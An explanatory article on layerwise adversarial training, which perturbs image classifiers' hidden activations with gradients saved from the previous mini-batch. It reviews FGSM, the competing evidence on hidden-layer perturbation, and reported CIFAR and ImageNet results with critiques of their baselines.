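# Layerwise adversarial training: perturbing hidden activations as a regularizer

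## What are adversarial perturbations, and why apply them inside a network?

Layerwise adversarial training trains image classifiers by adding small, deliberately harmful changes to the numbers passing between a neural network's layers, mainly to improve the classifiers' performance on ordinary images. Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues introduced it in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2018). Researchers still cite the paper because the same general idea is now applied to large language models under the name latent adversarial training. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2018 paper as its source for the technique.

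### Layers, losses and overfitting

An image classifier of this kind is a chain of layers. The first layer takes in pixel values, and the last produces a score for each possible label. Each layer in between multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. These in-between layers are called hidden layers (later papers tend to use "latent"). The nonlinear function might be a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, or a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit.

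Training uses a measure of error called the loss, written J, which is high when the scores disagree with the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers gives, for each number, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Backpropagation computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, and a single backward pass yields the gradient for every weight and every hidden activation. Ordinary training uses only the gradients for the weights. It runs a mini-batch of examples, often a hundred or so, forward through the network, runs the gradients backward, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next mini-batch.

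A big network can push its loss close to zero on the training images by fitting their incidental details, but do worse on images it has not seen. This is called overfitting. A regularizer is anything added to training that improves performance on unseen data. Dropout, a standard regularizer, sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step so that no unit can depend too heavily on another. Batch normalization rescales each activation to mean zero and variance one across the mini-batch, then applies a learned scale and offset. Engineers use it mostly to speed up training, but it also regularizes well enough that some networks no longer need dropout.

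However, a network that is easy to train may not behave steadily. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026) proved that the sensitivity of a network with batch normalization to small input changes can grow exponentially with depth, even when strict limits on every layer's weights make each layer look stable.

### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

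An adversarial perturbation exploits that sensitivity with a small change, chosen using the model's own gradients, that raises the loss. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for the smallest alteration that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. Their altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled a column of them "ostrich". Their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, show how much these changes differ from random noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to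 zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the way small changes add up across many inputs. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average absolute value of m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n. With m = 0.1, changing each input by only 0.01 raises the sum by about 0.8 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and by about 150 for the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image.

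Networks built from ReLUs and similar units behave in a nearly linear way over short distances, so the same reasoning suggests a quick attack. For a small change r to the input x,

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + ∇J · r

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the pixels. If no entry of r may exceed ε in size, the last term is largest when every entry takes the full size ε and the sign of the matching gradient entry:

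r = ε · sign(∇J)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues write FGS). It takes one gradient computation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues needed an iterative search. At ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions, so they have no ceiling either. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small steps of this kind and pulls the result back inside the ε limit after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted PGD for both training and testing.

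### Why training on harmful data might help with harmless data

Adversarial training feeds such examples back to the network with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized a mixture of two losses,

α · J(x) + (1 − α) · J(x + r)

with α = 0.5, so that the clean image and its perturbed copy counted equally. They recomputed r at every step against the network as it then stood. The protective effect was large: the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the error on ordinary test digits fell too, from 0.94% to 0.84% in a network that already used dropout. That is ten images out of ten thousand, which is not much to go on. A larger version gives better evidence. It overfitted without adversarial training, with 1.14% error, and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it, although the experimenters had also changed the rule for deciding when to stop.

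Why should this happen at all? Training on x + r with the label of x asks the network to give a steady answer in a small neighbourhood of each example. A function that fits the training set by bending sharply around individual points cannot do that. One family of models allows an exact version of the argument. A kernel model computes a fixed list of features φ(x) from the input and predicts with a weighted sum of them. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let an adversary shift the features by any vector of length up to δ, and showed that the worst squared error it can cause is

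(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where y is the true value, f(x) the prediction and ‖f‖ the overall size of the model's weights. Training against the worst case therefore amounts to fitting the data while paying for large weights, which is very close to ridge regression, a regularizer that statisticians have used for decades. The corresponding worst case over raw inputs is generally intractable. So there is a mathematical reason to prefer perturbing features, at least when the features are fixed in advance. A neural network learns its features, and this turns out to matter.

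Training with random noise takes less computation than training with adversarial perturbations and can also make a network's output steadier, but in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and barely raises the loss. A maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with ±ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) compared random and adversarial perturbations on ordinary test data. They perturbed word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a text model. Attackers have no access to these vectors, so the perturbation served only as a regularizer. On movie reviews, every adversarial variant beat every random one, and a variant that also learned from unlabelled reviews cut the error from 7.39%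 to 5.91%.

The two aims need separate measurements. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test data. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test data perturbed by a particular attack at a particular ε, and a figure for it means little unless both are stated. Improving one kind of accuracy does not necessarily improve the other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks at ε = 8/255. The best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but the 98 adversarially trained models in this group still had clean accuracy 7.59 points lower, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

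So the gain on MNIST digits does not automatically carry over to photographs. Training that protects photograph classifiers against strong attacks usually lowers their accuracy on unperturbed images. Anyone who wants adversarial perturbations mainly as a regularizer therefore has reason to try applying them differently, for example in the hidden layers.

### The disagreement over hidden layers

The first evidence that perturbing hidden layers helps was encouraging but limited. Szegedy and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs. For each layer, they kept a separate pool of adversarial examples, which were altered versions of that layer's output used to train all the layers above it. They mixed these pools into the original training data and kept replacing a random part of each with new examples. The test error was below 1.2%, compared with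 1.6% for a network of this size with only a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. They saw an improvement only when they generated examples for each layer's output, and the examples for higher layers seemed significantly more useful than those for the input or lower layers. They called these initial observations and planned a systematic comparison.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, reported nearly the opposite. Training with FGSM perturbations on hidden units with unbounded activations made those activations very large, and perturbing the input usually worked better.

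For example, a ReLU unit with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 2 to the next layer. A perturbation of 0.1, a tenth of the activation, shifts that contribution by 0.2. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights and offset by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100, the activation becomes 100 and the outgoing weight 0.02. The contribution is still 2, so the network computes the same function. But the perturbation of 0.1 is now only a thousandth of the activation, and it shifts the contribution by 0.002. This rescaling lowers the loss on perturbed data without the network learning anything about the images.

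The kernel formula has the same gap once the features are free to change. If φ(x) grows by a factor of 100, ‖f‖ can shrink by the same factor without changing the predictions, and the penalty shrinks too. Pixels do not have this problem because the data fix their scale. Sigmoid units also have a bounded output, and Szegedy and colleagues used a sigmoid network. That probably explains much of the disagreement. It also fits another observation in the 2014 paper, that perturbing the input and perturbing the hidden layers worked about equally well in models whose units saturate, meaning that their outputs level off.

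There are ways to stop a network from enlarging its activations until a fixed-size perturbation has little effect. Miyato and colleagues normalized word embeddings to a fixed mean and variance because a text model could otherwise make them huge. Batch normalization doesn't prevent this growth in hidden layers, because the learned scale factor that follows it can enlarge the activations again. Goodfellow and colleagues tried rotating the hidden activation vector through a small angle. Rotation moves a vector in proportion to its length, so larger activations don't weaken the perturbation. Maxout networks trained successfully this way, but the regularizing effect was much weaker than that of additive perturbations on the input, so dealing with activation growth was not enough by itself to make hidden layers the better place to perturb.

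A related difficulty is that a single ε treats all units alike. This is reasonable for pixels, which share a scale, but Casper and colleagues point out that hidden units may not, so the same ε can be trivial for one unit and very large for another. They tried a limit that adjusts for scale and found no clear difference in results, so the problem may matter less in practice than it seems.

Goodfellow and colleagues also had reservations about perturbing the final hidden layer, which is followed only by a weighted sum that produces the class scores. A network with at least one hidden layer can in principle approximate any function, including one that stays flat around each training point, but the weighted sum alone cannot. They therefore expected perturbations there to cause underfitting, a poor fit even to the training data, and they did observe it. None of their best results with hidden-layer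 perturbations involved the final hidden layer. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that higher layers are more useful, since in a network with two hidden layers the higher one is the final one. The 2014 paper gives no error rates for its hidden-layer runs, and the 2013 result comes from a very small network, so neither result establishes what happens in a deep network built from ReLUs and batch normalization. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues described the earlier work as inconclusive and studied such deep networks.

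### The cost of a fresh perturbation

Deep networks also made the experiment computationally demanding. The 2013 procedure ran a separate optimization for each adversarial example at each layer, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues judged cumbersome even for networks of five to ten layers. FGSM takes far less computation, but it still roughly doubles the work of training because it needs a forward and a backward pass to find the perturbation, then another of each to train on the perturbed data.

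One backward pass gives the gradients for all the hidden layers, so a single extra pass is enough to perturb every layer at once. But perturbations computed this way don't account for one another, because changing a lower layer's activations also changes the activations above it and makes their gradients out of date. Updating those gradients layer by layer takes another pass for each layer, and ten-step PGD takes about ten extra passes wherever it is applied. The extra computation is still a problem, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes a new training objective largely to avoid these repeated passes. Layerwise adversarial training avoids them by reusing gradients already computed for the previous mini-batch.

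## How does layerwise adversarial training work?

### The ideal problem and the shortcut

The reused gradients stand in for the solution to a much harder problem. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues write X for all the activations in a network, starting with the input image itself, and R for a matching set of perturbations, one vector r_l for each layer l. Ideally, R would solve

maximize J(θ, X + R, y) over R, subject to ‖r_l‖∞ ≤ ε for every layer l, and f(X + R) ≠ y

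where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and f(X + R) for the label the perturbed network assigns. The first condition says that no entry of any perturbation may exceed ε in size. The second says that the network must get the image wrong. So the ideal is the most damaging combination of small changes to all the layers at once, worked out separately for each image. FGSM on the input is a rough solution to the special case in which only r_0 may differ from zero.

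Sankaranarayanan and colleagues add that the solution should push each image towards its "maximally confusing class", which they define as the class whose probability diverges most from that of the correct class. Taken literally, this seems to pick out an unlikely class. In the first version of the paper, from May 2017, they also described moving images towards neighbouring class centres, which is a different idea. The difference has no practical effect because they did not try to find such a class for every image at every step, which would take too long.

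Instead, they perturb each layer with the gradients that the network produced there for the previous mini-batch. This removes the maximization, so training no longer searches for the worst perturbation. It also means that they assume the misclassification condition is met. They claim that it is met as long as successive mini-batches have little overlap in their labels, and that any random shuffle of the data ensures this. They are right about the labels. With equally common classes, an image receives a gradient from an image of its own class about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But a gradient from another class doesn't necessarily make the network misclassify the image.

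### The training loop

The networks consist of convolutional blocks. Each block applies the same small filters at every position in the image, then batch normalization, then a ReLU. The method inserts an extra layer into each block, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call a gradient accumulation layer. (Today "gradient accumulation" usually means summing gradients over several mini-batches. Here each new gradient replaces the old one.) Training then goes as follows:

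1. Run the first mini-batch through the network without any perturbation, and run the gradients backward as usual.
2. As the gradient passes back through block c, save its sign, r_c = sign(∇_c J).
3. Run the next mini-batch forward, replacing the activation X_c in each block with X_c + ε · r_c.
4. Run the gradients backward from the resulting loss, update the weights, and overwrite every r_c with the new signs.
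5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining mini-batches. After training, remove the extra layers, which leaves an ordinary network.

Presumably, the tenth image in a mini-batch receives the gradient saved from the tenth image in the previous mini-batch. That gradient is also one weight update old, and the network computed it from activations that were already perturbed. Both of these differences probably matter much less than the fact that the gradient belongs to a different image.

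Because the extra layer sits after batch normalization and before the ReLU, the perturbation changes only units that were active for the donor. A ReLU passes no gradient back through a unit whose input was negative, so the saved sign for that unit is zero. If a unit that was active for the donor is well below zero for the recipient, adding ε won't bring it above zero, so the ReLU still outputs zero. Within a block, the perturbation therefore changes the ReLU output only for units that were active for the donor and are active, or nearly so, for the recipient.

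### How large the perturbation is

The algorithm shows a single ε, but during training its size differs from layer to layer. An appendix to the first version gives the rule:

ε_l = ε · (M − m)

where M and m are the largest and smallest entries of the gradient at layer l. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose ε from 10, 20 and 30 using held-out data. They tuned it only for a VGG network (a plain, deep stack of convolutional layers) on CIFAR-10, reused the value everywhere else, and found that training was not overly sensitive to it. These values look huge next to an input limit of 8/255, but they multiply gradient entries that are usually tiny. If the loss is an average over the mini-batch, as it usually is, each image's gradient is also divided by the number of images, so the same ε gives a smaller perturbation in a larger mini-batch.

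The rule also makes the perturbations shrink as training succeeds. An image that the network classifies correctly and confidently has a gradient close to zero, so M − m shrinks, and the perturbations with it, once the network fits nearly all its training images. With a fixed ε, FGSM perturbations stay the same size throughout training.

A network can weaken a fixed-size perturbation by enlarging its activations, and scaling the perturbation by the gradient range makes this easier. In the earlier ReLU example, enlarging the activation a hundredfold cut the shift caused by a perturbation of 0.1 from 0.2 to 0.002. It also made the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation a hundred times smaller. If the whole layer grows like this, the scaling rule cuts the perturbation from 0.1 to 0.001, and the shift falls to 0.00002.

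Batch normalization doesn't stop the network from enlarging its activations to make the perturbation relatively smaller, because the perturbation comes after the learned scale factor. In a plain stack of blocks, the next block's normalization cancels the effect of scaling up all the activations by the same factor, so the network doesn't need to shrink any weights to compensate. Scaling ε with the spread of the activations would have prevented this workaround. The networks may have made little use of it in practice, since a penalty on large weights can hold the scale factors down, but the first version doesn't report the activation sizes needed to check.

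### Cost and memory

The basic method reuses gradients, so it needs no extra forward or backward pass. The first version of the paper reports that training with it takes as long as training an ordinary network, and that training with FGSM takes twice as long, whether FGSM perturbs the input or the hidden layers.

A "joint" variant averages the loss on clean activations with the loss on perturbed ones. The basic method leaves out the clean loss, so after the first mini-batch it trains only on perturbed activations. The first version of the paper lists the joint variant at twice the ordinary training time, probably because the clean loss needs its own forward and backward pass, though the paper gives no reason. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used this variant for their Wide ResNets, the largest networks in that version, so those results required extra training time.

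Saving gradients takes memory. A layer with 64 channels (the outputs of 64 filters) of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 activations per image. For a mini-batch of 128 images, the saved gradients take about 34 megabytes at four bytes per value. Since only the signs matter, two bits per value would be enough, reducing the total to about 2 megabytes. That is modest for one layer, but the total grows with the number of layers in the network.

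Saving each image's own gradient from the previous epoch (the previous pass through the training data) would be more accurate, but it takes far more space. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the same layer would need about 13 gigabytes at four bytes per value. "Free" adversarial training, a 2019 method that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) examine in *Fast is better than free*, avoids this storage by running the same mini-batch several times in a row. Each backward pass updates the weights and also supplies the next perturbation for those images. The method runs for fewer epochs to limit the total computation.

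### Does a gradient from another class push towards that class?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues attribute the method's effect to the donor usually having a different label. They write that the perturbations are therefore "directed towards an adversarial class", and that resisting them makes the network's representations more discriminating. A first-order approximation of the kind used to derive FGSM gives a way to check this explanation.

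Let g_j be the loss gradient at some layer for the recipient j. If we perturb the layer with the recipient's own signs, the loss changes by about

ε · ⟨sign(g_j), g_j⟩ = ε‖g_j‖₁

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖g_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This can't be negative. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, derive the result for hidden layers and show that, for small perturbations, the contributions of several layers simply add up. With signs from a donor i, the change is instead about

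ε · ⟨sign(g_i), g_j⟩

which can be anything from −ε‖g_j‖₁ to +ε‖g_j‖₁. Park and Lee remark that gradients from the preceding mini-batch are not necessarily optimal. This expression allows for something worse, namely that they lower the loss.

The last layer is simple enough to work through by hand, though neither version of the paper contains a worked example. Suppose the perturbation is added directly to the class scores. The network turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is then the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. Suppose also that there are three classes, A, B and C. A recipient from A with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has the gradient (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and a donor from B with probabilities (0.1, 0.8,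 0.1) has the gradient (0.1, −0.2, 0.1).

| Source of the saved signs | Push on the scores of A, B, C | First-order change in the recipient's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient itself | −, +, + | +0.4ε |
| Another image of class A | −, +, + | +0.4ε |
| An image of class B | +, −, + | −0.2ε |
| An image of class C | +, +, − | −0.2ε |

A donor from class B makes a recipient from class A easier to classify. The donor's gradient points in the direction that raises the donor's loss, which is away from B. Adding it to an image of class A lowers the score for B and raises the score for A, the opposite of what the explanation requires. Only a donor from the recipient's own class makes the recipient harder to classify, and shuffling is supposed to keep those pairs rare.

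If the donors' classes are equally common, the changes average out to zero, because one donor in three adds 0.4ε and each of the other two subtracts 0.2ε. This holds for any number of classes, because the donor's signs at this layer depend only on its label. Averaged over all labels, they shift every score equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about zero-mean random noise, whose expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero. To first order, then, gradients from other images are on average no more harmful at the last layer than random noise.

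The explanation fails here even with larger perturbations. A donor from another class raises the correct score by at least as much as any other score, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one at any ε. Only donors with the same label can do that, and on CIFAR-10 they make up about a tenth of the pairs, so a network's accuracy could fall from 91.9% to no lower than about 83%.

The explanation would work if the method subtracted the saved signs. A donor from B would then push the recipient towards B and raise its loss by 0.2ε. But the formula has a plus sign in both versions of the paper. The first version cites public code for the base networks but not for the method, so readers can't use it to check whether the explanation or the printed formula is wrong.

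All this strictly holds only for the last layer. In the actual method, the gradient passes back through several layers of weights and ReLUs before the network saves it, so the label alone no longer determines its signs, and the effect of the perturbation in these earlier layers has to be measured.

### What the measurements show

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of a normally trained CIFAR-10 VGG network at test time, using the same ε at every layer and omitting the gradient-range factor. For comparison, they also perturbed the layers with random noise of the same intensity.

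| ε | Accuracy with saved gradients | Accuracy with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| 0.02 | 69.4% | 91.85% |
| 0.04 | 48.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.06 | 34.6% | 85.8% |

The saved gradients greatly reduce accuracy, while noise of about the same size has very little effect, so the direction of the gradients matters. An accuracy of 34.6% is also far below the roughly 83% that the last-layer case allows, so the mechanism in the worked example with the printed sign isn't the cause. The shortcut also doesn't guarantee the misclassification that the ideal objective requires, because the network still classifies about a third of the images correctly at the largest ε.

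The first version compares the saved gradients with FGSM on the input. FGSM reduces accuracy from 92.4% to 53.28% at ε = 0.05 and 33.85% at ε = 0.2, while the layerwise perturbations reduce it to 48.56% and 14.19%. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that perturbing all the layers together is more adversarial than perturbing the input alone. The accuracies fit that conclusion, but the two methods don't have the same perturbation budget. FGSM may change each pixel by ε once, while the layerwise method may change every activation by ε in one layer after another, and the effects build up. A change of 0.2 in a pixel is also not equivalent to a change of 0.2 in a hidden activation. A fairer comparison would perturb the same layers by the same amounts, using each image's own gradients. They trained a network with such perturbations but didn't include them in this comparison.

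They also tried applying the saved gradients to the input alone, and the drop in accuracy was negligible. This is probably their most informative test, because it shows that the harm from another image's gradient depends on where it is applied.

Later work on the input layer suggests something similar, although it uses saved perturbations only as a starting point and then takes a fresh FGSM step. Wong and colleagues saw "little reason to believe" that a perturbation for one mini-batch would suit the next. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their network reached 42.37% accuracy under PGD when training started from the previous mini-batch's perturbation, 44.01% when it started from random noise, and 0% when it started from zero. They concluded that the benefit comes from starting at a nonzero point, almost regardless of which one.

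Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, compared perturbations from the previous mini-batch with perturbations from each image's own history. The best network trained from the previous mini-batch's perturbations reached 47.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Using each image's perturbation from the previous epoch gave 47.94%, and using a running record of its gradients over all earlier epochs gave 49.00%. Perturbations from the same image were therefore slightly better, although by the end of training the previous-epoch version had fallen slightly behind the previous-mini-batch one, at 46.83% against 47.17%. All these networks also took a fresh gradient step, so the differences are a poor guide to what happens when the saved gradient is the whole perturbation.

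Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that hidden-layer perturbations generalize across images, which could explain why saved gradients work in the hidden layers. This is plausible because a hidden channel responds to the same kind of feature in every image, whereas a pixel's effect depends heavily on the image content at that position. However, once training has settled, shifting a whole channel up or down has almost no first-order effect on the average training loss. Batch normalization ends by adding a learned offset to each channel, exactly where the method adds its perturbation, and the gradient for that offset is by then close to zero. A harmful direction shared across images would therefore have to vary across positions in the image, or raise the loss in a way that the first-order approximation misses.

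The damage could come from curvature. Park and Lee approximate the second-order effect of a small change by the square of its first-order effect, which is never negative. If donor gradients align strongly with recipient gradients, some in the same direction and some in the opposite one, the first-order effects can cancel on average while the second-order effects all raise the loss. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so both effects would be small. This would explain why noise does so little harm, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation on this method.

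A reversed sign in the program would also fit the data. If each donor pulled its recipient towards the donor's class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall towards 10%, the share of pairs with matching labels. The measured accuracy levels off at about 14%, but a network guessing among ten classes would also score near 10%. Separate accuracy figures for pairs with matching and differing labels would distinguish these explanations, but the first version doesn't include them.

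## Does it improve accuracy and robustness?

It is unclear why the saved gradients do so much damage, but training with them raised accuracy on ordinary test images in every comparison that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported. They used VGG, AlexNet and two ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry activations past some layers. The CIFAR figures below are averages over five runs.

| Network | Images | Ordinary training | Layerwise training | Gain in points |
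|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% ± 0.3 | 92.65% ± 0.2 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 90.27% ± 0.4 | 91.1% ± 0.3 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 91.53% ± 0.3 | 94.1% ± 0.2 | 2.57 |
| VGG | CIFAR-100 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% ± 0.3 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 64.0% ± 0.2 | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 68.2% ± 0.4 | 71.4% ± 0.5 | 3.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.1% | 59.2% | 3.1 |

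Each network gained more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000 and overfitting is a bigger problem there. Chance is unlikely to explain the gains, since even the smallest is more than three times its standard error if the ± figures are standard deviations. The ImageNet result is harder to judge because it has no ± figure. It also comes from AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, so the gain may not carry over to newer networks.

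Layerwise training also works alongside dropout. On CIFAR-100, VGG reached 69.8% accuracy with neither, 70.5% with dropout, 72.3% with layerwise perturbations and 73.1% with both. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compare 70.5% with 73.1% to argue that their method beats dropout, but the second figure includes dropout. Comparing dropout alone with layerwise perturbations alone is fairer, and still favours their method. On CIFAR-10, dropout and layerwise perturbations are nearly level, at 92.5% and 92.7%.

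Most of the benefit appears when the perturbations reach the deeper layers. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout or random alteration of the images, ordinary training gave 89.4% accuracy. Perturbing the layers up to the first pooling layer (a layer that shrinks the grid of activations) gave 89.5%. Extending the perturbations to the second, third, fourth and fifth pooling layers gave 89.62%, 90.24%, 91.1% and 91.3%. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that higher layers were more useful. But each extension also perturbs more layers, so the experiment can't show whether perturbing the deep layers alone would work as well.

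### How strong were the baselines?

The ResNet baselines look weak. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced ResNets, reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 91.25% for ResNet-20 and 93.03% for ResNet-56 with ordinary training. Against those figures, layerwise training does not improve ResNet-20's accuracy, and the gain for ResNet-56 falls from 2.57 points to 1.07.

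Data augmentation probably explains part of the difference. He et al. randomly flipped the training images and shifted them by up to four pixels, by cropping them from a padded frame. Sankaranarayanan et al. only flipped them. They did this both with and without their regularizer, so their comparison is fair in that respect, but a regularizer can help more when the training images vary less. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, tested a related hidden-layer method with and without augmentation. On CIFAR-100, it cut a large network's error by 5.37 points without augmentation but by only 1.07 points with it.

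The missing crops may not fully explain the baselines' low accuracy, though. *Adversarial Noise Layer* (You, Ye and colleagues, 2018) used the same training schedule with crops added, and its ordinary ResNet-56 still reached only 91.55%. So the schedule may also have lowered the baselines' accuracy. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also stopped their ResNet baselines early because these had begun to overfit, while the perturbed networks trained for all 300 epochs. Reporting a baseline's best result favours it, but stopping early may have skipped the later reductions in step size, which usually raise accuracy.

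No one appears to have independently replicated these results. You et al. list error rates for layerwise adversarial training next to those for their own method, but they apparently copied the layerwise numbers from the 2018 paper, since these match to the last digit.

The comparison on Wide ResNets has a weaker design. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the joint variant to train WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels. Over five runs, its error averaged 3.62% on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% on CIFAR-100. They took the baseline errors, 4.00% and 19.25%, from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) rather than training a baseline themselves. Those baseline networks trained for 200 epochs. The layerwise networks apparently trained for 300, and the joint variant doubles the work in each epoch, so their training used about three times as much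 computation.

Wei and Ma trained the ordinary network themselves and got errors of 3.82% on CIFAR-10 and 18.85% on CIFAR-100. Measured against these baselines, the gain from layerwise training falls from 0.38 to 0.20 points on CIFAR-10 and from 2.15 to 1.75 on CIFAR-100. With a tuned dropout rate, they reached 3.52% on CIFAR-10, which is better than the layerwise result, and 18.77% on CIFAR-100. Their figures are the lowest error during a single run, which gives them an advantage in a comparison with five-run averages. Even so, the CIFAR-10 gain is doubtful, but layerwise training still beats all of these baselines on CIFAR-100.

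### Which layers, and whose gradients?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also trained several versions of one network on CIFAR-10, without augmentation or dropout, and tested each on clean and FGSM-perturbed images. Both FGSM-trained versions average the clean and perturbed losses, as the joint variant does.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | FGSM, ε = 0.04 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
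| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| FGSM on hidden layers | 90.9% | 87.79% | 83.85% | 69.92% |
| Previous-batch gradients | 91.2% | 87.95% | 83.84% | 68.37% |
| Previous-batch gradients, joint loss | 91.5% | 86.07% | 81.38% | 64.76% |

Moving the FGSM perturbations from the input to the hidden layers raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points, from 88.7% to 90.9%. Replacing each image's own gradients with previous-batch gradients raised it by another 0.3 points, or 0.6 with the same joint loss. These last two differences are small compared with the variation between runs in the other experiments, and this table has no ± figures. Previous-batch gradients therefore seem to work about as well as each image's own, and their main advantage is that they take less computation.

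The 2.2 points may overstate the advantage of hidden layers. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, argue that perturbed images lower clean accuracy partly because their activations have different statistics from those of clean images, which disrupts batch normalization when both share the same layers. Their method, AdvProp, perturbs only the input and gives perturbed images separate batch normalization layers, which are discarded after training. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The input-FGSM network in the table apparently didn't use separate layers. The 2018 paper also doesn't give the ε used to train that network, and too large an ε could have lowered its clean accuracy.

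You et al. provide more evidence on whose gradients to use. They measured how closely the gradients of different images align, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), in a small network trained briefly on MNIST. Pairs of images from class 0 averaged 0.77, while pairs matching class 0 with each of the other nine classes averaged between −0.13 and 0.09. You et al. conclude that a gradient from the previous batch may fail to raise the loss. This resembles the last-layer calculation, in which only donors from the recipient's own class made the recipient harder to classify.

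They therefore tried two alternatives. One computes each image's own gradient with an extra pass. The other saves one gradient per class and applies it to images of that class in the next mini-batch. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 network reached 92.19% accuracy with ordinary training (14.26 seconds per epoch), 93.81% with each image's own gradient (27.57 seconds) and 93.68% with same-class gradients (15.83 seconds). Reusing a gradient from the same class thus kept nearly all of the gain and added little training time. Both alternatives also outperformed layerwise adversarial training, which reached 92.65%, but You and colleagues also used crops, varied the size of the perturbations at random and scaled them by the spread of each layer's activations, so matching the classes may not be the reason.

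Their controls show that direction matters during training too. Random noise lowered VGG-16's accuracy slightly, to 92.08%. Reversing the sign of each image's own gradient made the image easier to classify. This cut test accuracy to 45.69%, although training accuracy reached 99.6%. The reversed perturbation probably revealed the correct label, so the network could fit the training set without learning much about the images. A gradient from a randomly paired image avoids this risk because it depends on the other image's label.

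*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) computes one shared perturbation per class with three PGD steps and applies it at a single hidden layer. The perturbation raises the loss for classes with below-average accuracy and lowers it for the others. A 110-layer ResNet trained this way had a 21.92% error on CIFAR-100, 0.73 points lower than with an earlier method that perturbs only the class scores. Perturbing several layers was only marginally better than perturbing the best single layer, so perturbing every layer may be unnecessary.

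### How robust are the networks?

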